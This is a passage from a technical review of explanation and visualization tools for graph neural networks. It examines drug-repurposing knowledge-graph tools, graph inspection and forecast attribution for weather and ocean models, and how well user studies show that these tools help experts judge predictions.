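Huang and colleagues reused this design in TxGNN Explorer, a free online tool that covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. It keeps the list of top-ranked drugs, the embedding plot and the paths. Users can also set a threshold for the importance of links. A higher threshold gives a cleaner drawing, but users should check whether a path they find convincing still appears when they change the threshold slightly.

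One published case concerns Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and often involves autism. TxGNN's top suggestion was zolpidem, a sleeping pill. The explanation links zolpidem to autism through GABRG2, a gene for part of the receptor the drug acts on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sedative seems a poor choice for an underdeveloped brain. But they cite anecdotes and some clinical studies in which zolpidem had the opposite of its usual effect, temporarily improving speech and alertness in people with severe brain injuries or developmental disorders.

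The path was useful because it helped the researchers decide where to look for evidence. But it was just as consistent with the drug worsening the symptoms, since a drug that acts on GABRG2 could make them better or worse. The evidence of benefit came from outside the model, and the researchers looked for it after seeing the prediction. They also describe cases for two other rare diseases, both of which agree with medical evidence. Three chosen cases can't show how often a search like this would find evidence against the drug.

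TxGNN also has a source of information that its paths don't show. Rare diseases have few links in the graph, so the model looks for diseases that share genes, symptoms or other neighbours with the one in question, and mixes in their embeddings:

$$\hat{h} = c\,h_{\text{similar}} + (1-c)\,h, \qquad c = 0.7e^{-0.7n} + 0.2$$

Here $h$ is the disease's own embedding, $h_{\text{similar}}$ is a weighted average of the similar diseases' embeddings, and $n$ is the number of links the disease has (judging by the notation, only links of the type being predicted, such as known treatments). The similar diseases get a weight of 0.9 when the disease has no such links and about 0.55 when it has one, and the weight approaches 0.2 as the number of links grows.

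A drug for a rare disease may therefore rank highly mainly because it treats a similar disease. A path from the drug to the rare disease won't show this, even if every link in it is accurate. Listing the similar diseases and their weights beside the paths would, and doctors could easily judge whether the comparison made sense.

### Adding a language model

Experts also find the links in these paths too vague. In *HypoChainer*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) interviewed four biomedical researchers. One pointed to two genes with the same "cell differentiation" label and said their actual roles were probably very different. HypoChainer adds a large language model that can explain a link in more detail, and lets experts build their own hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting one path at a time.

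An expert first asks a chatbot which predictions are relevant to a research question. At this stage the chatbot takes its suggestions from the local database, which lowers the risk that it will invent something. The expert chooses a prediction, examines its path, and asks the language model for a possible mechanism. The tool then shows items from the knowledge graph that match this mechanism alongside the neighbours of the nodes in the path.

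From these paths, the expert writes a hypothesis chain, a series of general statements joined by relations such as "affects" or "leads to". A path includes a specific drug and a specific protein, whereas a step in a chain might be "drugs that treat movement problems". The system retrieves predictions that match the chain, and a chart shows how many satisfy each combination of steps. If 200 predictions match the first and third steps but only two match the second, the expert knows to reconsider the second step.

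In the published case, two specialists were looking for new uses for epilepsy drugs. Their first chain, about ion channels, fitted most of the predictions they were examining but not the high-scoring ones for Huntington's disease. They noticed that trinucleotide repeat expansion, the genetic fault behind Huntington's, appeared in none of the predictions for it. The language model suggested that this was because no drug treats the fault directly, and mentioned its connection to a family of enzymes called HDACs. After revising their chain, the specialists found a path they had overlooked:

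entinostat → *decreases activity of* → HDAC1 → *interacts with* → histone H4 → *gene associated with* → Huntington's disease

The first link shows what the drug does to the protein. This is clearly more useful than "targets" because an expert can consider whether reducing HDAC1's activity is desirable in this disease. The specialists proposed combining HDAC inhibitors with three drugs that relieve symptoms.

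This worked as a way of finding an idea worth testing, but it is much weaker as confirmation of the idea. The specialists revised their chain several times, and a graph with 18 million links will contain something that matches most reasonable hypotheses. The language model's suggestion about HDACs also drew on the literature, so it's unsurprising that the literature supports it. A stricter test would fix the chain in advance and check whether it picks out drugs that later succeed in experiments.

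Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can still make things up. This is especially risky because experts can add relationships from its answers to the knowledge graph, where a mistake could later look like evidence. The researchers limited these additions to small updates they had verified against public knowledge graphs.

### A score that users can trace completely

A simpler model makes it possible to show exactly how each piece of evidence affected the result. Alnouri, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *molIEreVIS*, describe a tool for a pipeline that the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim uses to find new diseases for a known mechanism of drug action. The pipeline isn't a GNN. It gathers evidence from genetics, gene activity, proteins and the scientific literature, converts each source into a number between −1 and 1, and adds the numbers using weights that experts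 chose:

$$M = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the converted evidence from source $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Negative values count against the disease. (The literature contributes two numbers, one for recent publications and one for all of them.)

The main display is a flow diagram with eight layers. Bands run from the drug's molecular targets to the data sources, then through the conversion and weighting to the score. Supporting and opposing evidence remain separate until near the end, so users can see how much one reduces the other. Clicking a band opens the data behind it, down to the abstract of a single paper, with highlights on the passages the text-mining program counted as support.

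This lets users find mistakes in the calculation itself. The researchers traced the score for psoriasis and a drug mechanism that blocks the protein IL1RL2, a known treatment approach. The evidence from gene activity contributed almost nothing to the score because its supporting and opposing parts nearly cancelled out. In an earlier layer, however, there was far less opposing evidence than supporting evidence. The step that puts everything on a common scale had distorted the balance.

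For example, if there are 40 units of support and 4 of opposition, and each amount $x$ is converted to $x/(x+1)$, the support becomes 0.98 and the opposition 0.80. A tenfold difference leaves a net value of only 0.18. In a GNN, a similar distortion could be spread over hundreds of numbers in an embedding, and nobody could point to the step that caused it.

Users can also change the weights or switch off a source and see how the ranking changes. This is useful for a drug of a completely new type, which would otherwise rank low because few people have written about it. The score can still be wrong, since the experts may have chosen poor weights and the text-mining program may have misread a paper, but users can find and question the weights and the program's readings.

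Like DrugExplorer, molIEreVIS can show paths, but Alnouri and colleagues use them as a separate check on whether the connection makes biological sense. The paths come from PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph that the scoring pipeline doesn't use. One problem with this check is that there can be thousands of equally short paths. Another is that PrimeKG and the pipeline name diseases differently, so users have to confirm that they are looking at the right disease.

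### What a path proves about the model

DrugExplorer's paths look like a record of the model's reasoning, but the model doesn't work that way. Both it and TxGNN calculate an embedding for the drug and another for the disease, and only then compare the two:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = \sum_k h_{\text{drug},k}\; w_k\; h_{\text{disease},k}$$

The weights $w_k$ are specific to the relation, such as "treats". For example, suppose the embeddings are $(2, 1)$ for ibuprofen and $(1.5, -1)$ for pain, and both weights are 1. Then $s = 3 - 1 = 2$ and the probability is 0.88. The score is positive because of the first number in each embedding. But ibuprofen's 2 blends messages about COX, ibuprofen's known uses, the enzymes that break it down and everything else nearby in the graph, and the formula has no term for the path from ibuprofen to pain.

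The tool constructs that route afterwards by joining the links that GraphMask scored as important and that connect the drug to the disease. A link near ibuprofen and a link near pain may matter for separate reasons, but the drawing will still show them as one chain.

The importance scores are also less specific than they appear. According to the formula that Huang and colleagues give, GraphMask decides whether to keep a link using only the messages from the nodes at its two ends, not the drug and disease that the user asked about. The link between ibuprofen and COX would therefore get the same score whether the question was about pain or Alzheimer's. The software documentation, PyPI's *TxGNN*, supports this reading, since it describes training the explainer once for a relation such as "indication" and saving the results for the links in one file. A drawing seems to be specific to one drug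 and one disease mainly because of which links lie between them.

Here is how the tools compare:

| Tool | What produces the score | Where the path comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DrugExplorer, TxGNN Explorer | A comparison of separate embeddings | Important links, joined afterwards |
| HypoChainer, drug data | Embeddings from a GNN | A separate path-finding program |
| HypoChainer, cancer data | Weighted paths between genes | The same weighted paths |
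| molIEreVIS | A weighted sum of evidence | A separate knowledge graph |

In HypoChainer's drug data, the path-finding program learned from examples of known drug mechanisms, so its paths should look plausible. A plausible path is therefore very little evidence about why the GNN gave a high score. The cancer model, by contrast, follows and weights paths through the graph to predict pairs of genes that kill a cell only when both are disabled, so a path it displays was part of the calculation.

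For models that compare embeddings, a tool could test whether a prediction depends on the two halves of a path in combination. Suppose $s$ is 2.0, and deleting either the link next to the drug or the link next to the disease lowers it to 1.2. If deleting both also gives 1.2, the prediction depended on the two links together, as expected of a real chain. If deleting both gives 0.4, each link contributed separately, and the path joining them mostly doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction.

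The Kempner Institute's *With TxGNN, Kempner Researchers Introduce an AI “Dr. House” to Find Treatments* describes the paths as a trail that experts can follow to check for plausibility and safety. The paths are good for checking plausibility because each link is a recorded fact or association that an expert can investigate. They are less useful for checking safety, since a path shows one way in which a drug might affect a disease, and the danger usually comes from the drug's other effects.

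DrugExplorer draws important links thicker. Three of the medical professionals who tried it said that small differences between the explanations and real biology, such as the meaning of line thickness, could be confusing. Thickness shows how important a link is to the model, but users can easily mistake it for the strength of the biological relation, for example how tightly a drug binds to a protein. A link may be important to the model even when the drug binds very weakly to the protein. Labeling the scale "importance to the model" would help, as would showing binding strength separately where researchers have measured it.

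### Missing facts and popular nodes

A tool can only draw paths through facts in its graph. Huang and colleagues say that TxGNN's graph may need more information on which genetic variants cause disease and on how microbes interact with the body, which matters for infectious diseases. It may also contain biases and outdated facts. An expert who finds no good path for a drug can't conclude that there is no mechanism, since the mechanism may be unrecorded.

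These gaps affect the predictions as well as the drawings. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compared five simpler embedding models with a GNN and found that performance depended much more on the amount of data and the density of links between nodes than on model complexity. The GNN even predicted links between drugs and proteins slightly better after the researchers removed the part that reads a drug's chemical structure. Little-studied diseases, for which doctors most need new ideas, are therefore likely to get both worse predictions and thinner explanations.

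Well-studied proteins have the opposite problem, with so many links that they can connect almost any drug to almost any disease. *DrKGC* (2025) limits this by capping the number of links a gene or protein can have in its training data. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) keeps all the nodes but selects only the most informative path for each meta-path, which should help screen out routes through something as general as the nucleoplasm. If a tool did this for a model like DrugExplorer's, experts would have a more useful list of mechanisms to investigate but a less accurate picture of the model, because the model received the nucleoplasm links along with all the others.

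## Inspecting graph construction and forecasts on a map

Designers of a GNN that forecasts the weather or the ocean choose the graph's links themselves, whereas links in a drug knowledge graph are supposed to record facts. The chosen links determine which locations the model can pass information between, so a bad forecast can result from choices made before training starts. *GNN-VIEW*, from ETH Zürich, lets developers check such a graph on a map in a web browser and later trace a trained model's forecasts back to the input data.

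### From the grid to a mesh and back

Weather data usually come on a grid of latitudes and longitudes. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe a model with 1,038,240 grid points, each with 227 values such as temperature and wind at different heights. Passing messages among so many points would be very expensive, so GraphCast does most of its work on a coarser graph called a mesh. It makes a forecast in three steps:

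1. Each of the 40,962 mesh nodes gathers data from the grid points near it.
2. The mesh nodes exchange messages with each other through 16 layers.
3. Each grid point gathers the results from nearby mesh nodes. The model turns them into a predicted change over the next six hours and adds it to the latest known state.

Feeding each forecast back in as input extends it to ten days.

The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and every triangle is divided into four, six times over. The mesh keeps the links from every stage, which range from about 7,000 km down to about 110 km. The long links let information cross the globe in 16 layers, whereas the shortest links alone would carry it less than 2,000 km.

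Coastlines make it harder to build a mesh for oceans. The mesh in *Accurate Mediterranean Sea forecasting via graph-based deep learning* (Mediterranean model, 2025) keeps only the nodes that lie over the sea. In *Njord*, Holmberg, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) warn that removing land nodes from a ready-made mesh can break important connections. For Njord, their global ocean model, they instead group 676,736 sea grid points into 33,777 clusters and put a mesh node at each centre. They join neighbouring nodes into triangles, delete links that cross land, and add two coarser meshes to carry information further.

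Messages within a mesh follow the general form from the first section, and each depends on the two linked nodes and on the length and direction of the link. Every link in a layer uses the same learned functions, so the model can't easily learn to ignore a link that shouldn't be there.

### Faults in an ocean graph

GNN-VIEW has three modes. *Explore* draws the whole graph over a map. *Inspect* shows how many links enter and leave each node and how long the links are. The user sets upper and lower limits to highlight unusual cases. *Explain* deals with forecasts and needs a trained model.

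The designers demonstrate *Inspect* on Njord's graph. They first searched for grid points with no outgoing link to the mesh and found some in the Kara Sea, north of Russia. Under Njord's construction rules, a grid point sends data only to mesh nodes within 0.67 times the average mesh link length, and the published graph averages only 1.7 such links per grid point. A point can therefore end up with none where mesh nodes are sparse or where the land filter deletes a link.

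The forecast for such a point may still look reasonable, because the model adds its predicted change to the point's last known state, and the point still receives messages from the mesh. But conditions there cannot affect the forecast anywhere else. Holmberg and colleagues found that Njord's forecasts of ice thickness differed most from one another in places such as the Kara Sea, and attributed this to uncertainty about how the ice would move. If the trained model lacked the same links, that could be part of the reason.

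*GNN-VIEW* suggests reconnecting the isolated points or adding mesh nodes. Adding nodes might not be enough, because it also shortens the average link and therefore the distance over which grid points can connect.

The designers found two more faults in the mesh. One link crossed Wales, so the model could pass information directly between waters that land separates. Off western Denmark, some nodes had no links, which cut the Baltic Sea off from the rest of the ocean. In reality, water flows between the Baltic and the North Sea through straits, and Holmberg and colleagues' separate Baltic model was especially uncertain there.

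Njord's land filter deletes a link if its midpoint is closer to a land point than to a sea point, or if the link is longer than about 640 km. A link can cross a peninsula and still have its midpoint over water, which may be why the link across Wales was not deleted. In GNN-VIEW, a cut-off of 250 km isolated that link, while 200 km also included legitimate long links. The developer can see the effect of each cut-off on the map before choosing a limit.

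Length is an imperfect indicator of whether a link crosses land, though, because a short link can cross a narrow strip of land and a long one can lie entirely over open sea. Programs could check every link against a detailed coastline and list all isolated nodes and disconnected basins without anyone looking at a map. The map is more useful for deciding what to do with the results. For example, a program may classify a strait narrower than the grid spacing as land, but a developer who recognizes the strait on the map would keep the link through it.

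It is also unclear how much these faults affect the forecasts, because the designers did not retrain Njord on a repaired graph. Holmberg and colleagues did find that forecasts generally had lower errors with their clustered mesh than with an icosahedral one. But the clustered mesh also had 17% more nodes, so the improvement may not come entirely from a better fit to the coast.

### Two ways to trace a forecast

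In *Explain* mode, the developer uses maps and timelines of the model's errors to choose a target, meaning one variable at one place and time. The tool then gives every input value a score for its contribution to that prediction. It offers two methods. The slower one is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

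Here $F$ is the model's output, $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is a baseline. The method averages how strongly the output responds to input $i$ along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies this average by the change in input $i$. A positive score means input $i$ raised the prediction above its baseline value.

The faster method, Input × Gradient, measures the response only at the end of the line:

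$$\mathrm{IxG}_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Take $F = x_1x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, with a baseline of zero. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. Input × Gradient therefore gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$. For Integrated Gradients, the line runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3.$$

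These add up to 6, which is how much $F$ has risen from its baseline value of 0. The Input × Gradient scores add up to 12 because the method credits each input with the whole product, even though the product is zero unless both inputs are present.

Input × Gradient can also understate an input's contribution. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the output rises from 0 to 1 as a single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so Input × Gradient gives the input a score of 0 even though it caused the entire rise, while Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 1.

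The scores from Integrated Gradients always add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. This doesn't prove that each score is right, since scores of 6 and 0 would also add up to 6 in the first example. In practice, a program has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps. With GNN-VIEW's default of four steps, the scores accounted for 96% of the change in the median case among 50 forecasts with large errors. The gap was more than 5% in some cases, so the designers recommend eight steps for anyone with a suitable graphics processor.

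The scores also depend on the baseline. GNN-VIEW uses the average of every field, so its scores explain why a prediction differs from what the model would predict for an average atmosphere. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that this average may never occur. They describe a model of global temperature for which changing the baseline changed which regions were highlighted, because using each baseline meant asking a different question. For a hurricane, a developer might learn more from a baseline with similar weather but no storm.

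### Hurricane Laura

The designers tried *Explain* on a GraphCast-style model they had trained on a coarse grid, with points roughly 150 km apart. The model had to predict the atmosphere at 12:00 UTC on 27 August 2020, six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall as a Category 4 storm. Its inputs were the state of the atmosphere at 00:00 and 06:00, when the storm was at its strongest, so the forecast had to capture the storm's collapse over land.

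They compared two predictions for one point in Louisiana. The model accurately predicted the temperature about 800 metres up (at a pressure of 925 hPa). The same temperature field from six hours earlier dominated the ranking of inputs, and the important values lay close to the target.

The model predicted rainfall over the six hours poorly. No input dominated the ranking. The leading inputs were temperature and geopotential (a measure of the height of a pressure level) higher in the atmosphere, which describe the storm's surroundings more than the storm itself. Moisture, wind and earlier rainfall ranked low or were missing from the top ten.

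The designers hypothesize that, at such a coarse resolution, the model relies on correlations between rainfall and large-scale weather patterns instead of the processes that produce rain. They present this as something to test, and several other explanations are possible.

Rainfall may always produce a flat ranking in this model, even when the forecast is good. The comparison changes both the variable and the accuracy, so it can't show which one affects the ranking. The temperature result also comes partly from the model's design, which adds the predicted change to the previous temperature. The previous temperature would probably rank highly even if the model had learned very little about temperature. Scoring only the predicted change would be more informative.

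Weather variables are also closely related. Outside the tropics, for instance, differences in geopotential largely determine the wind a few kilometres up. A model could get much of its information about wind from geopotential, and wind would then rank low even though the model was using the right physics.

A good test would have three parts:

- **Compare good and bad rainfall forecasts.** The developer would collect many storms and check whether the ranking is flatter when the model gets the rainfall wrong. If it is just as flat for accurate forecasts, it doesn't explain the error.
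- **Change the inputs.** The developer would replace the moisture and wind near the storm with values from a similar but drier storm, and separately replace the large-scale pattern. If the hypothesis is right, the second change should affect the predicted rainfall more. Higgs and colleagues recommend changing related variables together, because altering one alone can create an atmosphere that is physically impossible.
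- **Change the resolution.** The developer would train the same kind of model on a finer grid. If coarse resolution is to blame, moisture and wind should become more important and the rainfall error should shrink.

Running the same input changes through a conventional physics-based model would show how much the rainfall should respond. Higgs and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Tian and colleagues, in which GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture. That comparison involved a different model and measure, but it gives reason not to assume that weather GNNs generally neglect moisture.

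An accurate forecast and a sensible map also don't prove that a model has learned the physics. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to predict a chaotic system with three variables and known equations, so they could calculate the correct sensitivities. The network's sensitivities were often least realistic where its forecasts were best. Errors hardly grow in those stable regions, so a model can forecast accurately there without having learned how the system works.

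Developers can also test the model by altering its internal numbers. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found a pattern in GraphCast that corresponds to tropical cyclones. Altering it changed the forecast hurricanes in physically consistent ways. Doing this to the Laura model would show whether its rainfall forecast depends on recognizing a cyclone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) offer a way to look for such patterns on a map. They found a combination of GraphCast's internal numbers that closely followed humidity in the tropics, but they treat this correlation as a starting point for further tests.

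### What the colours and rankings leave out

Each explanation in the Laura case consists of about 4.8 million scores, one for each of 166 input fields at each grid point. (The same variable at two times counts as two fields.) GNN-VIEW reduces these scores to two heat maps and a ranked list.

The heat maps keep the location and sign of the scores, but users can compare only two fields at a time. In the published maps, each panel has its own colour scale, set by the largest score in that panel excluding the target point. If the largest score is 0.5 in one panel and 0.01 in the other, both will reach the same deep red. A shared scale would show the difference in strength but could leave the weaker map almost blank, so letting users switch between separate and shared scales would help.

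The ranked list lets users compare all the fields, but it discards location and sign. For each field, the tool adds the absolute values of the scores across the globe and divides by the total for all fields. Suppose one field contributes 0.5 at a single point in the storm, and another contributes +0.001 at 500 points and −0.001 at 500 others. The second field's contributions sum to zero, but their absolute values add up to 1, so it gets twice the share of the first.

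This could have affected the rainfall ranking, since a field with many small scores spread over a large area can outrank one with a few large scores near the storm. A simple check would be to rank the fields again using only points within, say, 500 km of the target.

The error map also omits the sign, showing the size of the rainfall error but not whether the model predicted too much rain or too little. A developer would want to know that before looking for a cause. The map gives errors in standard deviations so that different variables are comparable, but this can make unimportant errors look large. When the designers collected the model's 50 worst predictions, vertical wind at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, appeared so often that they had to limit each type of variable to ten.

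Drawing the scores over a map of the weather would also be useful. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) does this for Aurora, a weather model that isn't a GNN. The tool can draw scores as contour lines over a coloured map of humidity, temperature or wind. In one example, a humidity forecast for Zurich depended more on areas over western France and northern Spain at longer forecast lead times, and the wind map showed air flowing from there towards Zurich. That makes the explanation plausible, but Koprolin and colleagues caution that visual agreement alone is not sufficient evidence of a physical mechanism.

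### Checks, speed and limits

To check whether the scores depend on what the model has learned, the designers replaced all of its weights with random ones five times and recalculated the scores each time. The random models' scores resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's scores, so the maps reflect more than the input data and the shape of the graph.

They also ran faithfulness tests on Laura, using 50 random predictions and 50 with large errors. Replacing the highest-scoring inputs with their averages changed the predictions more than replacing inputs at random. Input × Gradient also did well, which supports using it for a quick look. These results are encouraging, but the test uses the same averages that Integrated Gradients uses as its baseline, so inputs that matter relative to a different baseline could go unnoticed.

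Drawing time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. On an ordinary laptop, the server took 5.73 microseconds per link. At that rate, drawing all 3.5 million links in Njord's published graph would take about 20 seconds. Users normally zoom in on one region, which is much faster to draw.

A more important limit is that *Explain* scores input values but not links. A developer who finds the link across Wales in *Inspect* can't use *Explain* to see whether that link spoiled a forecast for the Irish Sea. Deleting the link and rerunning the model would give some indication, but retraining without it would be a fairer test because the model learned with the link in place. The tool also doesn't yet explain multi-step forecasts or ensembles, sets of alternative forecasts like those Njord produces.

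The designers have not run a user study. Joel Oskarsson helped develop both Njord and GNN-VIEW, so the ocean example shows what someone who knows the graph well can find with the tool. A developer who didn't know where to look might miss those faults, or find them just as quickly with a short program.

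## Whether the tools help people judge predictions

An expert can like a tool without making better decisions with it. Evaluations of GNN tools measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Liking* means people rate a tool highly or want to use it again. *Ease of use* means they can operate it and read its displays. *Insight* means they learn something about the model or data that they can then confirm. *Correct decisions* means they accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. A pharmacologist choosing drugs to test cares most about correct decisions, but few evaluations measure them.

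### The DrugExplorer experiment

Wang and colleagues measured the decisions of 12 medical professionals: five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. None knew the project beforehand. Each person judged 16 drug–disease pairs that the model had predicted, 12 of them correct and four wrong, and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5.

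Every participant saw four pairs with paths, four with a subgraph, four with lists of important neighbours, and four with only the model's confidence score. GraphMask supplied the explanations in all three formats, so any difference between them should come from the presentation. The researchers also varied the order of the pairs and formats between participants. This gave 48 decisions for each format:

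| Format | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Average time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 38 | 79% | 3.54 | 58 seconds |
| Subgraph | 32 | 67% | 3.17 | 92 seconds |
| Important nodes | 26 | 54% | 2.69 | 93 seconds |
| No explanation | 26 | 54% | 2.38 | 18 seconds |

People were significantly more accurate and more confident with paths than with nodes or no explanation. Paths and subgraphs differed significantly only in the time people took. Neither subgraphs nor nodes had a significant advantage over no explanation.

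Wang and colleagues write in their summary of the results that paths also did better than no explanation on time, but people took three times as long with paths, a difference of forty seconds. The researchers had predicted that people would take longer, since an explanation takes time to read. The delay hardly matters if the next step is a laboratory experiment.

The experiment supports using paths as a format, but it tested only single predictions, so it doesn't show whether MetaMatrix helps experts pick the best few drugs from a long list.

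### One experiment in two papers

Huang and colleagues report that TxGNN's explanations improved accuracy by 46% and confidence by 49%, compared with showing only predictions and confidence scores. This looks like a second success for paths, but the figures match the DrugExplorer results:

$$\frac{0.792}{0.542} = 1.46, \qquad \frac{3.542}{2.375} = 1.49$$

(These are relative gains. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points.)

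The other details match too. Both papers describe 12 participants with an average age of 34.25, and both assign the same participant numbers to the same roles, with P5 and P6 as the two former pharmacists. Both used 16 pairs, 12 of them correct. The DrugExplorer sessions took about 40 minutes plus a 25-minute interview, and the TxGNN sessions took about 65 minutes including the interview. The two papers almost certainly report the same sessions and should count as one experiment, although Huang and colleagues describe the DrugExplorer work as their pilot study, which suggests a separate, earlier test.

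The comparison between paths and no explanation may also be smaller than the 192 trials (12 people times 16 pairs) that Huang and colleagues refer to. If the data are the same, half of those trials used subgraphs or nodes, which leaves 96 for the comparison.

The reported p-value for the gain in accuracy is 0.044, just below the usual limit of 0.05. This means a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if paths had no effect. The researchers tested accuracy, confidence and time, and running more tests makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A strict correction for three tests would lower the limit to 0.017. The gain in confidence would still pass (p = 0.004), but the gain in accuracy would not.

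### Better judgement or greater acceptance

A participant who accepted all 16 pairs without reading anything would have been right 75% of the time. If the wrong pairs were spread evenly across the formats, this would give 36 correct decisions out of 48 in each format. The medical professionals made 38 correct decisions with paths, 2 more than they would have made by accepting everything, and 26 without explanations, 10 fewer.

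Paths could have raised accuracy either by helping people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones or by making people more willing to accept any prediction. Since three quarters of the predictions were correct, accepting more of them would raise accuracy even if people got no better at judging which were correct.

The main text of neither paper gives separate results for the wrong pairs, and the totals are compatible with both possibilities. The following table shows invented splits that add up to the published totals. The last column applies the same rates to a hypothetical list of 100 predicted drugs, ten of which work:

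| Possible split | Correct pairs accepted (of 36) | Wrong pairs rejected (of 12) | Total right | Drugs accepted from the list of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 6 | 26 | 6 that work, 45 that don't |
| Paths, if people accept more | 36 | 2 | 38 | 10 that work, 75 that don't |
| Paths, if people judge better | 28 | 10 | 38 | 8 that work, 15 that don't |

The last two rows show the same accuracy but would have different consequences for a laboratory. If people just accept more predictions, about 12% of the drugs they choose will work, hardly better than the 11% without explanations. If they judge predictions better, about a third will work. The ability to reject wrong predictions is especially valuable for a disease without any treatment, because a realistic list is likely to contain far more wrong predictions than right ones.

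If we again assume that the wrong pairs were evenly spread, the totals imply that paths didn't make people worse at recognizing correct predictions and probably made them better. With paths, people must have accepted at least 26 of the 36 correct pairs, because rejecting wrong pairs could have given them at most 12 correct decisions. Without explanations, they could have accepted at most 26. We can't tell from the totals whether people rejected more or fewer wrong pairs with paths.

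Some of the other results are consistent with participants accepting predictions more readily. In the questionnaire, eight of the 12 participants disagreed with relying on predictions that came without explanations, while 11 agreed that predictions with explanations were valuable. Huang and colleagues also found that participants were significantly more confident in correct predictions when they saw the explanations. If confidence in wrong predictions rose as well, the explanations were making people more confident in general. Without results for wrong predictions, Huang and colleagues' statement that paths helped experts "identify failure points" needs more support.

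### Ratings and interviews

Most other evaluations of GNN tools asked experts for their opinions. The GNNLens paper reports interviews with 12 people who had designed or applied GNNs, none of them co-authors. The experts watched a demonstration of a case study, were asked to follow the same steps to find the causes of errors, and then received a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts rated the tool's help with getting an overview of the results at 4.50 on average, with identifying error patterns at 4.25, and with analysing their causes at 3.92. The ratings fall as the task gets harder, and finding causes is the task that would help a developer fix the model. Ease of learning averaged 3.67, with the glyphs in the Projection View causing the most trouble, but willingness to recommend the tool averaged 4.42. These ratings suggest that the experts liked the tool and found it fairly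 easy to use. They don't show how often a developer would find a cause alone, because the experts followed a route that the designers already knew would lead to findings.

The two case studies are better evidence of insight, though the first is stronger than the second. In Cora-ML, one specialist noticed a paper labeled "Neural Networks" whose most prominent words were "markov", "model" and "chain". The specialist then checked the label outside the tool by reading the paper's title and content, and concluded that the paper belonged under "Probabilistic Methods". In Amazon Photo, the other specialist suggested giving class 7 products more weight in training, which might have fixed some of the errors, but the case study ends before anyone retrains the model.

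The feedback on RekomGNN came from the nine collaborators who had met its designers every two weeks. They liked seeing how far a recommended item was from the analyst in the graph, and one engineer thought that finding connections between distant items would "possibly be super valuable". Brumar and colleagues observed that people needed time to learn how to combine the panels, but they couldn't suggest a specific remedy because each engineer judged quality in their own way. Nobody compared the engineers' star ratings with what analysts found useful.

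Alnouri and colleagues took more care to separate ease of use from usefulness when they tested molIEreVIS, the tool for tracing a weighted drug score. They watched three experts from Boehringer Ingelheim, none of whom had helped design it, use the tool for about 70 minutes each. The experts first did small tasks with a clear end point and then explored freely while thinking aloud. The researchers recorded hesitations and misunderstandings, and noted when an expert used something on the screen to reason about a disease.

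This revealed problems that a questionnaire might have missed. All three experts overlooked diseases that shared the same rank, and they hesitated mostly when changing the weights. They spent most of their free time looking at the underlying evidence, especially the highlighted paper abstracts. Two of the three thought the view with knowledge-graph paths contained too much information.

Some of what the experts found only confirmed what they already believed. One was pleased to find a drug mechanism's original use near the top of the ranking. Another looked up a disease, found a low rank and weak evidence, and said "I'm not surprised". Such checks are a sensible way to start using an unfamiliar tool, but they don't show that it can help experts correct mistaken beliefs. More promisingly, one expert found only a single path between a mechanism and a disease and said they would "definitely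 have missed this", though it is unknown whether the path led to a better decision.

### A task with a known answer

The HypoChainer study used a task that participants could fail. It randomly assigned 12 graduate students in bioinformatics and biomedical engineering to two groups, each with three PhD and three master's students. One group used HypoChainer, and the other used a simpler version that had a language model but lacked both retrieval from the knowledge graph and the view for building hypotheses.

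The students investigated haemophilia B, a bleeding disorder that none of them had studied. The designers had chosen five predictions whose paths partly matched the known mechanisms of two drug treatments, both of which they had removed from the training data. After 30 minutes of training, the students had 90 minutes to build a hypothesis that retrieved at least three of the five predictions but fewer than 300 in total. The upper limit is a good feature because a hypothesis vague enough to match everything would fail.

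Four of the six HypoChainer users succeeded, compared with two of the six in the other group. This is encouraging but very weak evidence, because a difference at least this large in HypoChainer's favour would occur about 28% of the time if the two versions were equally good. All three PhD students succeeded with HypoChainer, but only one master's student did, so the tool may mostly help people with some research experience.

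HypoChainer users gave significantly higher ratings for the logical coherence of their hypotheses (5.67 against 4.17), but also found the tool more complex and somewhat harder to learn. The two groups gave similar ratings for the clarity of the paths. The simpler version lacked both the retrieval and the hypothesis view, so the study can't show which of them helped. Retrieval alone might account for the higher ratings, in which case the visual part of the tool contributed little.

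### Text compared with graphs

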